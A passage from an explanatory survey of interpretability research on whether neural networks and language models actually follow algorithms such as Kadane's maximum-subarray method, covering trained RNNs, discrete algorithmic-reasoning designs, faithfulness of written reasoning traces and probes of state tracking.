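For the 432-parameter network, they looked for units with a recognisable job. They first rescaled the units, which is harmless because ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z) for any positive k. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones therefore leaves the network's answers unchanged. After this, two of the 16 units, numbers 2 and 4, turned out to receive almost nothing from the rest. Call their values p and q. To a good approximation,

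p(t) = ReLU(p(t-1) + q(t-1))

q(t) = ReLU(x(t) - p(t-1) - q(t-1)).

The first ReLU has no effect, since p and q are never negative. For the second, the researchers used the identity

ReLU(a - b) = max(a, b) - b.

This is a rearranged form of the identity behind the hand-built Kadane network. Setting a = x(t) and b = p(t-1) + q(t-1) gives

q(t) = max(x(t), p(t-1) + q(t-1)) - (p(t-1) + q(t-1)).

The part subtracted at the end is p(t), so

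p(t) + q(t) = max(x(t), p(t-1) + q(t-1)).

Both units start at zero, so their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. On its own, p is the maximum up to the previous step, and q is the amount by which the newest number raised it. On the running example they would take these values:

| t | x(t) | p(t) | q(t) | p(t) + q(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
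| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | -3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | -1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | -5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

These two units match m and d, which the hand-built Kadane network uses for its best sum, with the same weights of 1 and -1 in the same places. The only difference is that q reads x(t) directly from the input, while d reads s(t-1) from another unit and so runs one step late. The pair ends at 4, the largest entry, when its input is the entries, and at 6, the largest sum, when its input is s.

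So gradient descent can find at least this half of a Kadane network, though only approximately and on a different task. But finding such a pair in a network trained on the maximum-subarray problem wouldn't show that the network runs Kadane's algorithm, because the crude rule of picking the largest entry needs the same pair. The researcher would also have to check that the pair's input comes from a unit that computes ReLU(s(t-1) + x(t)).

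### Why recognisable units were not enough

Three more units build on the first two. The same identity shows that, after t steps, they hold approximately these values:

- Unit 7 holds the largest number so far minus x(t).
- Unit 6 holds the largest number so far, leaving out x(t-1), minus x(t).
- Unit 1 holds the largest number so far, leaving out x(t-2), minus x(t).

Zero again replaces the maximum if no number is positive. These values are useful because leaving out the largest number changes the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it. After the list [2, 7, 5], unit 7 holds 7 - 5 = 2 and unit 6 holds 5 - 5 = 0. Their difference, 2, is the amount by which 7 exceeds the second-largest number. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units that include all ten leave-one-out maxima, and it reached 99% accuracy.

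This still didn't explain the trained network. Most of its other 11 units have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. They also hadn't worked out how much the approximations matter. The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of lists, and an idealised description of five units doesn't predict how often small deviations will push the wrong position's score to the top. The hand-built network's 99% accuracy would overestimate the trained network's accuracy by 3.7 points, which is about the typical error from testing the trained network on just 33 random lists.

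The researchers expect that a good estimate would have to combine this kind of analysis with the case-by-case method for the smaller networks, mostly automatically. They posed finding one as an open challenge and said that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

Two readers took up the challenge in the online discussion. One studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the input each receives from the other units is close to

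α(δ)·M + β(δ)·max(S, 0),

where M and S are the largest and second-largest numbers so far, δ is the number of steps since the largest appeared, and α and β depend on the unit. This formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance, although only about 95% for some subsets. It agrees with the description of unit 6, whose input from other units is M unless the largest number came last, when it is max(S, 0). But the reader had fitted the formula to activations and could only partly derive it from the weights. The fit also left open how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

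The other reader set every number except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Its mistakes therefore seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers. Switching off almost any unit reduced accuracy sharply, so the network must depend on more than the five recognisable units. This reader also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, and that the output weights convert the angle along it into a position. The network encodes the answer somewhat differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first.

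The second reader then worked out which ReLUs are active for each pair of positions. Once these are known, the network's remaining steps reduce to a single matrix for that pair. This is progress towards an explanation, but the posted results described how the outputs arise and did not include an estimate of the network's accuracy.

### Competing with sampling on other networks

Untrained networks have proved easier. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of a feed-forward network with random weights without running the network. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling. Hilton compared random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expected trained networks to be much harder. The Center also launched a prize contest for better methods, beginning with networks of eight hidden layers and 256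 units per layer (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

This work is motivated by a conjecture that the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) called the matching sampling principle, which holds that some mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as random sampling. A stronger version, that some mechanistic estimate can always do strictly better, has since run into problems. Sampling with N inputs has a squared error proportional to 1/N, so the sum of its squared errors over N = 1, 2, 3, ... grows without limit. The stronger version conjectured that some mechanistic estimate always keeps the corresponding sum finite.

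Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a formal version of the principle. They verified the counterexample in the proof checker Lean. It doesn't refute the original principle, but "mechanistic" still has only an informal definition. The researchers had hoped to replace that definition with a formal requirement that an estimator strictly outperform random sampling. The counterexample is one obstacle to this, and another is that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly, often outperform random sampling even though they aren't mechanistic.

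### A network that imitates a hidden Markov model

Reading the weights can also reveal a mechanism that researchers might not have thought to test for. Torre, Viscione and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), trained recurrent ReLU networks to imitate a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at every step, with probabilities that depend on its current state. In their simplest case, the process has two states. Each state emits its own symbol 99% of the time, and the process has a 5% chance of switching state at each step.

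The most closely analysed networks had 150 hidden units and received 100 fresh random numbers per step. Training rewarded them for producing sequences with the same statistics as the model's. They had no step-by-step trace to match, because their random inputs were unconnected to the model's random choices.

Torre and colleagues found that such a network had only one resting point, rather than a separate one for each state of the model. Without input, the hidden state always settled there. With random input, it circled through two regions, moving slowly within each and quickly between them. Each region made a different symbol likely.

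The researchers used the recurrent weights to find what triggers the switch. Two groups of three units, called kick neurons, are involved. Units in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Larger groups of units accumulate the random input until it pushes one group of kick neurons above zero. Silencing the kick neurons kept the network in its current slow region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the other region. Changing units outside the groups that accumulate random input didn't stop the switching.

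For models with three to five states in a chain, the networks did not develop additional slow regions. The finer differences in output came from how the output weights mapped the same orbit to outputs. A check for five separate resting points would therefore have failed, even though the network reproduced the model's statistics.

This account is better tested than the one for the 432-parameter network, since interventions confirmed the role of the units. But Torre and colleagues set out to explain how the switching works. To meet the Alignment Research Center's standard, they would also have to deduce from the weights how closely the network's statistics match the model's.

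### Complete accounts of larger networks

Language-model researchers also struggle to get from recognising parts of a network to explaining the whole. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems with more direct practical use. *AlgZoo*, which was partly a response to the debate about such goals, argued that the field had put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding very complex ones.

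A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Full understanding has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

Single units in language models may nevertheless be easier to read than researchers used to think. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that these units are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires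 changing many units, though most of those units represent related concepts. These results make it more likely that researchers could recognise a unit for the current sum in a large network. Recognising units still wouldn't resolve the difficulty with the 432-parameter network, where several units had clear roles but the network's accuracy didn't follow from them.

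## Can a network be made to follow the algorithm?

Researchers have made networks follow several algorithms, although the designers of the most faithful networks supplied much of the algorithm themselves. Some researchers change the training objective. Others restrict the information a network can pass from one step to the next to little more than the algorithm's state.

### Rewarding the right dependence

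An algorithm's next step usually depends on only a small part of its data. For example, bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring entries that are out of order, first swaps the 2 and the 1 in both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3]. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pairs of inputs like these, using Hint-ReLIC, the method whose insertion-sort score appears earlier.

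One training method enlarges an input in a way that should leave the algorithm's next step unchanged. Suppose that step makes node 2 the parent of node 4 in a depth-first search. The network has a vector for each candidate parent of node 4. The loss is lower when node 2's vectors in the original and enlarged graphs are similar to each other and unlike those of the wrong candidates. This loss replaces the usual one on predicted hints.

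On heapsort, the score on larger inputs rose from 32.12% to 95.16%, while a network without hints got 68.50%. Part of the gain came from a simpler change that Bevilacqua and colleagues also made, adding a reversed copy of every pointer hint. This change alone raised the heapsort score to 49.13%. On insertion sort, it accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

Suitable pairs are easy to make for Kadane's algorithm, because adding entries after position t can't change c(t) or b(t). This training would penalise a network for using entries the algorithm hasn't read yet. But Bevilacqua and colleagues didn't include the maximum subarray among their 17 tasks, and they scored only final answers, not the steps in between.

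### Training on swaps

An interchange intervention, which copies part of one run into another, can be used for training as well as testing. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, assigned each of an algorithm's variables to a place in the network, made the same swap in both, and used the algorithm's answer as the target:

loss = Σ over bases b and sources s of error(network's answer after the swap, algorithm's answer after the swap).

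In the earlier example, where a current sum of 5 replaces -2 after the third entry, the target would be 11. If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Their smallest example is a network that reports whether two inputs are both 1. It has two hidden units,

u = 0.45·x(1) + 0.05·x(2) and v = 0.05·x(1) + 0.5·x(2),

and answers yes if u + v is above 1. This is right for all four inputs. The algorithm stores each input separately, but each unit here also contains a little of the other input. Copying u from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) should change nothing, since the first input is 1 in both. Instead, u + v falls from 1.05 to exactly 1.00 and the answer becomes no. The network fails six of the 32 possible swaps. After one training update on a single swap, it passed all 32.

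A larger experiment used images of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The test images had certain digits in corners where they never appeared during training. Geiger and colleagues assigned each digit to one quarter of an early layer of an image network.

| Training | Correct answers on test images | Correct answers after swaps on test images |
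|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Also trained to make each digit decodable | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Swaps | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Swaps, but only between matching corners | 0.09% | 16.88% |
| Ordinary training with image quarters swapped | 90.90% | 92.00% |

Training the network to make the digits decodable, which is roughly what a hint loss does, didn't help. Training on internal swaps helped only when they moved digits between corners, which exposed the later layers to combinations missing from the training images. Swapping parts of the images did nearly as well, so much of the benefit here may have come from the new combinations. On a language task, however, swapping parts of the inputs gave perfect answers but very low accuracy after internal swaps, and only training on internal swaps did well on both.

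For Kadane's algorithm, copying the current sum from step 12 of one run into step 3 of another would be equivalent to moving a digit between corners. The network would then have to handle large sums early in an array.

A network can pass every swap test even if parts with no assigned variable affect its output. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) found this in small transformers trained on known programs until they had 100% accuracy on swaps. A stricter version of the training also swaps the unassigned parts and penalises any change in the answer. This worked when those parts were tested with swaps, but setting their activations to zero still had some effect on the output. Zeroing is a cruder intervention that many consider unreliable.

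The strict method can also fail. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), researchers tried it on 30 more programs and discarded 21 because the trained transformers didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. When the method succeeds, the score on swaps is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary network, because the training directly rewarded that score. Swaps on longer arrays with larger sums would be a fairer test.

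### Removing the memory between steps

*On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* proposes ForgetNet, which removes the hidden state that the standard CLRS network carries between steps. ForgetNet computes each step from only the original input and the predicted hints.

| Task | Standard network | ForgetNet | ForgetNet with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.33% | 97.12% | 74.31% |
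| Insertion sort | 70.62% | 95.19% | 98.40% |
| Floyd-Warshall shortest paths | 53.00% | 38.14% | 56.32% |
| Maximum subarray | 63.67% | 64.57% | 78.97% |

ForgetNet beat the standard network on 23 of the 30 tasks, but it can be hard to train. Early in training, the predicted hints are mostly wrong, so each step starts from a worse state than the one before. The gated version keeps some of the old hidden state by multiplying each number in it by a learned factor between 0 and 1, and a penalty pushes these factors towards zero. This version beat the standard network on all 30 tasks. On Floyd-Warshall, the amount of old state it kept fell to nearly zero during training, and the trend was generally similar on other tasks.

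If the gate also closed on the maximum subarray, the two versions of ForgetNet ended up nearly the same in structure, and their 14-point difference came from easier training. That would fit the earlier evidence that Kadane's recurrence is easy to express but hard to learn. Both versions can still reread the whole array at every step, so neither has to rely on its predicted sums.

Removing the memory doesn't remove every source of error. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained a network much like ForgetNet on breadth-first search. In all 23 training runs, it was exact on the deep, dense graphs where six of their networks with memory had failed. But on shallow graphs of 800 nodes, where many nodes had far more neighbours than in training, it found the right parent for only 69% of nodes. The cause was again the number of neighbours. When they trained without the number of neighbours as an input,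 even the networks with memory were exact on every test graph.

### Forcing the state into a finite set

ForgetNet's predicted hints are still continuous numbers, so a slightly wrong hint can make the next one worse. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) prevents this by forcing every node and edge into one of a fixed, finite set of states after each step, which removes small errors as long as the network picks the right state.

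A choice between states has no useful gradient, so during training the network uses a weighted mixture of states, and the weight gradually shifts until almost all of it is on one state. In testing, the network uses only the state with the highest score.

Each node also receives a message from just one neighbour. Ordinary attention takes a weighted average of all the neighbours' messages, which dilutes the right one in large graphs. If the right neighbour has 100 times the weight of each other neighbour, it contributes 87% of the average among 16 neighbours but only 6% among 1,600.

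Numbers such as distances can't fit into a finite set of states, so the network stores them separately. They affect its choices only by breaking ties, for example when a node must pick the nearest of several equally suitable neighbours. The network changes a number by setting switches. For the number on an edge from node i to node j, the rule is

new s(i, j) = inc + keep·s(i, j) + push·s(i),

where inc, keep and push are each 0 or 1 and depend only on the discrete states. Take an edge of length 2 that leaves a node at distance 3. With keep and push on and inc off, the result is 5, the distance to the next node by this route. The network learns when to add, and ordinary arithmetic does the adding.

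Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained these networks on six graph problems with at most 16 nodes, using teacher forcing. In all five training runs, every network got every node right on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. On shortest paths at that size, a pointer graph network got 84.5% of nodes right but made at least one error in every graph. Without the finite states, their design did no better than such baselines.

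The design also makes it possible to prove that a trained network follows the algorithm. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, so the number of possible cases is finite however large the graph is. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked every case for their trained networks and confirmed that each transition matched the algorithm's. This proves that the networks run the algorithm correctly on every graph, which testing them on sample graphs could not do.

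Finite states alone don't make a network learn the algorithm, though. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on breadth-first search without hints, none was perfect even on validation graphs. A network with k node states tended to use them to label the first k distances from the source, a rule that has too few labels for deeper graphs. Most of its correct answers were within those k distances.

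### A discrete insertion sort

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this approach to insertion sort after finding that the standard network took a shortcut. Their version moves each new entry left one place at a time. In the list [2, 4, 6, 3, 7], the 3 swaps with the 6 and then with the 4. Because the 3 is larger than the 2, the inner loop then ends and the algorithm moves on to the 7.

Every position has one of six roles, such as "left side of the current comparison" or "next entry to insert". The network stores the role as a four-bit code and the entry as a separate number. After each comparison, it determines whether to swap the two entries and which roles the positions take next.

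The hard part is the end of the inner loop. When the comparison between the 2 and the 3 ends the loop, the 7 must become the current entry, but the 7 isn't next to either of them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a virtual node that reads the whole chain and sends a summary to every position. They also trained this node directly to distinguish steps where the loop continues from steps where it ends.

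| Training on lists of 16 entries | Sorted at 16 | Sorted at 64 | Sorted at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the loop-end signal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The roles and numbers were also 100% correct at all three lengths. This is impressive because a random list of 16 entries needs about 60 swaps on average, while one of 128 needs about 4,060. The 0% is harder to interpret, since a network that mishandled only the end of every loop could still fail on every list. The result does show that having the information available wasn't enough for the network to learn to use it.

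The designers supplied a great deal by hand:

- a chain in which entries move only between neighbouring positions
- the result of every comparison between neighbours
- the six roles and their codes
- a separate mechanism for moving numbers
- the correct roles and numbers after every step, as training targets
- the virtual node and its loop-end signal

The network only had to learn how each comparison should affect the swaps and the roles. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge this tradeoff and leave open whether a network could learn the states and the global signal by itself.

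### Learning from visible actions

A network can sometimes learn suitable internal states without being trained on the algorithm's own. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion trained small recurrent networks to do arithmetic on a grid in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026). At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. The training data recorded what an expert program read, wrote and did, but not its internal states.

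After training on 25 recorded runs of binary addition, with numbers of at most three digits, the best networks added numbers of 5,000 digits, which can take 50 million correct actions in a row. The researchers grouped similar hidden states to extract a finite-state machine from a trained network, and proved that the machine adds numbers of any length correctly. The proof extends to the network itself only if we assume that its hidden states never leave the extracted pattern. Tests support this assumption but don't prove it.

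The training data didn't force this outcome. Papazov and colleagues constructed a machine with 14 states, three more than the expert's 11, that reproduces every run on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no general procedure can take two such machines and calculate a test length that guarantees they always agree.

This method would hide only the bookkeeping in Kadane's algorithm. A machine with finitely many states can't hold sums of unlimited size, so it would have to write the current sum and the best sum on the grid, and the recorded actions would reveal both.

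### A discrete design for Kadane's algorithm

Kadane's algorithm makes two choices per entry: whether to extend the current run or restart it, and whether to update the best sum or keep it. Let E(t) be 1 for "extend" and 0 for "restart", and let U(t) be 1 for "update" and 0 for "keep". The rules become

c(t) = x(t) + E(t)·c(t-1)

b(t) = U(t)·c(t) + (1 - U(t))·b(t-1).

The network would choose E and U, and ordinary arithmetic would do the rest. The right choices are to extend when c(t-1) is above zero and to update when c(t) is above b(t-1). On the running example, they are:

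| t | x(t) | Is c(t-1) above 0? | First choice | c(t) | Is c(t) above b(t-1)? | Second choice | b(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no | restart | 1 | yes | update | 1 |
| 3 | -3 | yes | extend | -2 | no | keep | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | no | restart | 4 | yes | update | 4 |
| 5 | -1 | yes | extend | 3 | no | keep | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | yes | extend | 5 | yes | update | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | yes | extend | 6 | yes | update | 6 |
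| 8 | -5 | yes | extend | 1 | no | keep | 6 |
| 9 | 4 | yes | extend | 5 | no | keep | 6 |

The endpoints need no further choices, because a restart moves the start of the current run to t, and an update copies that start and t to the best run. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network couldn't run this design unchanged, because it doesn't yet support interactions between different kinds of number, such as the current sum and the best sum. Something outside the network would have to supply the comparisons, as in the discrete insertion sort.

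If the designer supplies the answers to both questions in the table, and each choice can depend only on its own question, the network has four possible rules for each choice: follow the answer, do the opposite, always choose 1 or always choose 0. Exactly one of the 16 combinations is Kadane's algorithm. A researcher could check a trained network by trying both answers to both questions, four cases in all. A network that passed would match the algorithm's trace on arrays of every length.

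A perfect match would then show conclusively what the network computes, since its sums are in labelled places and its answer comes from them by construction. But it would provide very little evidence about what networks can learn through training, because this one would only have learned which of 16 rules to use. It also wouldn't be evidence that an ordinary network trained on the same task works this way.

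The experiment would be more informative if the network had to learn the comparisons. It might learn to update the best sum only when c(t) is above 1.01 times b(t-1). With 16 whole numbers from -5 to 5, no sum can exceed 80, and this rule gives the correct best sum on every such array. It fails on twenty 5s followed by a 1, where the best sum should rise from 100 to 101 but stays at 100. A perfect match on arrays with much larger sums would show that the network had learned an accurate comparison that the designer hadn't supplied. The researcher could next remove the correct choices from the training targets, and then the separate storage for the two sums, to find out which of these the network can learn for itself.

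## Do language models track an algorithm's state?

Language models often hold information about an algorithm's current state. However, the best-studied transformers mostly combine information from many steps in parallel, and don't seem to update the state one step at a time.

A researcher can compare Kadane's table with both the steps a language model writes out before it answers and the states a probe decodes from its activations. The two can differ. For example, a model could write "current sum: 3" but get its answer some other way, or it could write nothing and still have the 3 in its activations.

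### Printing an algorithm's steps as text

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* turns the CLRS benchmark's recorded algorithm runs into text. For insertion sort on [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], the model should write [2, 5, 4, 3, 1], then [2, 4, 5, 3, 1], then [2, 3, 4, 5, 1], and finally the sorted list.

The benchmark prints only the variable that ends up as the answer, because printing every recorded value would make some traces too long for a small model. For Kadane's algorithm, that variable would be the location of the best run so far, and the trace would omit the current sum. In the array [5, -9, 2], for example, the algorithm restarts at the third entry, but the best run is still the first entry alone, so the written trace would be the same whether or not the model had tracked the restart.

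The benchmark's makers trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on all thirty algorithms at once. It could barely handle inputs larger than those in training, whereas graph networks on the original benchmark handle inputs four times as large. The makers suspect the model does worse because it has to write its answer one piece at a time, while a graph network can predict all the parts together. But they scored only the final answer, so their results don't show whether the steps were right.

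### Correct answers after invalid steps

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, checked every written step. They trained transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid by writing out a run of A*, a search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored. At each step it takes the open cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It moves that cell to a closed list and adds the cell's free neighbours to the open list. The two lists are the algorithm's state. Since every line of the trace records one change to a list, a checking program can rebuild the state and flag any illegal step, such as closing a cell that isn't on the open list.

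One model trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, each with a correct trace. It found a valid path in 79.9% of new mazes of this kind, and 97.7% of those paths came after a valid trace. For a model trained and tested on cave-like mazes with loops, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%.

The researchers then trained a model on 50,000 loop-free mazes whose correct traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long (tokens are the units of text a language model reads and writes).

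| Length of the correct trace | Mazes with a correct path | Correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

A single bad line makes a whole trace invalid, so longer traces would fail more often even if the model's error rate per token stayed constant. But this explains only part of the drop in valid traces from 87.9% to 51.8% on the longest traces. A constant error rate would have lowered the figure to only about 78%.

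In about 8% of its responses across five kinds of maze, the model trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes also wrote a search in which every step was legal but gave a different path from the one the search led to. The model had either derived the path incorrectly from its search or found it in another way.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026) found a similar pattern in school mathematics. Two of them also worked on the maze study. Their word problems state a set of quantities in random order, and each line of the solution calculates one quantity from earlier ones. They trained a small transformer on correct solutions with up to 15 operations. The share of its correct answers that had an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23.

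About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no formatting or arithmetic errors, and nearly all of these used the wrong quantities in at least one line. This mistake is easy to make with Kadane's algorithm. After the fourth entry of the running example, the current sum and the best sum are both 4, so the line "4 - 1 = 3" is correct if the 4 is the current sum and wrong if it is the best sum. The same confusion at the ninth entry would give 6 + 4 = 10 instead of 1 + 4 = 5. Anyone checking a written trace should therefore have the model name the quantities it uses, and should include steps where the two sums differ.

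### Training on the steps of another problem

If a model needs correct steps to find its answers, training it on irrelevant steps should make its answers worse. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by pairing each maze with the trace of a different maze, while keeping the correct path as the answer. The resulting models never wrote a valid trace. Yet on loop-free mazes, the model trained on swapped traces found a valid path 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained on paths alone. On cave-like mazes, the rates were 89.1% with swapped traces and 56.2% with correct ones, and a second pair of training runs gave a similar gap.

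Puduppully and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in mathematics. They also scrambled the words in the first part of each training trace, which keeps the right names and values but makes that part unreadable.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
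| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

On hard problems, the model trained on other problems' traces did about as well as always answering zero, which scores about 15%, and slightly worse than a model that wrote no steps. The scrambled traces were never valid either, but they could still help because they contained values the model needed later.

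Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that irrelevant traces helped so much with mazes because the extra text works like an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely whatever the text means. They also found that swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. This suggests that consistency in the traces mattered more for these models' accuracy than relevance did.

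But their test of a larger model supports the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with the search written in ordinary sentences. After training on correct traces, it solved every new maze of the same kind, and every trace was valid. On another type of loop-free maze, it solved 99.3%, compared with 76.6% after training on swapped traces and 78.2% after training on paths alone. So a capable model can write out a faithful run of A*, and correct steps can improve its answers. On cave-like mazes, however, only 33.7% of Qwen3-8B's correct paths had a valid trace.

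Developers often train reasoning models further by rewarding correct final answers regardless of the steps, which can make the written steps less reliable. When Valmeekam and colleagues did this to the small model trained on cave-like mazes, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, accuracy also rose, but validity stayed at about 98%.

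None of these experiments shows how a model arrived at a particular answer. As Puduppully and colleagues point out, a model may reason correctly in its activations while writing an invalid trace. An experimenter can test whether a model uses its written steps by editing one. Suppose a model correctly writes a current sum of 4 after the fourth entry of the running example, and the experimenter changes it to 9. If the model continues from the 9, its next sums should be 8, 10 and 11, and its answer should be 11. If it recomputes the sum from the array, it should still answer 6.

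### Program states that never appear in the text

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked for states that were absent from a model's training text. They trained a transformer on programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around an 8 by 8 grid. Each training example contained five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The text never included the intermediate grids. By the end of training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

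The researchers then trained probes to decode the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. A probe could succeed even if the activations contained only a list of the commands, because the probe itself might learn to carry them out. To test for this, the researchers changed what the commands mean, worked out the states the robot would then pass through, and trained new probes to decode those states from the same activations. If the model stored only the list of commands, both sets of states should be about equally easy to decode.

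| Probe | Real meanings | "Left" and "right" exchanged | All five meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer nonlinear | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer nonlinear | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy was always lower for the changed meanings, which suggests that the activations contain some information about the real states. However, the large drops in the last column are partly due to a harder task. Two of the real commands only pick up or put down markers, which affects neither direction nor position. With all five meanings changed, every command turns or moves the robot. Exchanging left and right is a fairer comparison, and it lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 5.9 points. Even this drop could come partly from the grids in the prompt, which show where the robot ends up under the real meanings.

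The method that Jin and Rinard call an intervention changes what the probe learns but not the model's activations, so it can't show whether the model uses the decoded states to write its programs.

### Ruling out rival methods

Li and colleagues did change activations, in the experiments on reshuffled objects described earlier. To rule out rivals to the merging method, they also compared probe accuracy at each layer with what each method predicts. For sequences of 100 reshuffles, the predictions were:

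| Method | States that a probe can decode at layer l | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reshuffle per layer | l out of 100 | 3% | 6% |
| Merging neighbouring blocks | 2^l out of 100 | 8% | 64% |
| All reshuffles together | all of them, after a fixed number of layers | same for every length | same for every length |

They trained models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sequences of this length. Probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected from merging. The first method is implausible because the main model, Pythia-160M, has only 12 layers. The third method was more plausible, since a transformer could in principle handle all the reshuffles of three objects in a fixed number of layers, but the researchers found no sign that any model did.

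In the models that computed parity first, some attention heads in the early layers picked out the reshuffles that take an odd number of swaps. The activations for the six possible orders of three objects formed a triangular prism, with the even orders on one triangular face and the odd orders on the other. The researchers found neither these heads nor early parity information in the models that merged directly.

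Earlier training could determine which method a model learned. Models first trained on parity alone later used the parity method, while those first trained on artificial documents in which certain reshuffles tended to occur together always merged directly. So two transformers with the same design could learn different methods for the maximum-subarray problem, and checking one wouldn't show which method the other uses.

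### Tracking the contents of boxes

The models in these experiments were all trained on the task itself. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* instead tested general-purpose models on short texts. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the".

At that last word, the researchers probed CodeLlama-13B for which box each mentioned object was in, and for whether an object was in the box in question. The first set of probes was less than 30% accurate, where guessing gives about 12%. The second was almost 90% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The model apparently gathered information about one box after the question identified it, rather than keeping a record of every box as the text went on.

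It also had an odd way of handling removals. The activations for a removed object carried a tag that made the model less likely to name that object, whichever box the instruction had mentioned. In the original test texts this did no harm, because no object appeared in two boxes. The researchers predicted three situations where it would cause mistakes, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out:

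| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and later puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag from CodeLlama's activations corrected 66% of its mistakes in the first situation, 73% in the second and 24% in the third. The third also requires the model to get the order of the instructions right, which erasing the tag can't fix. This is stronger evidence than a good probe score, because the proposed method predicted specific wrong answers that the original tests had missed. The larger model's 1% shows that a method found in one model may not carry over to another.

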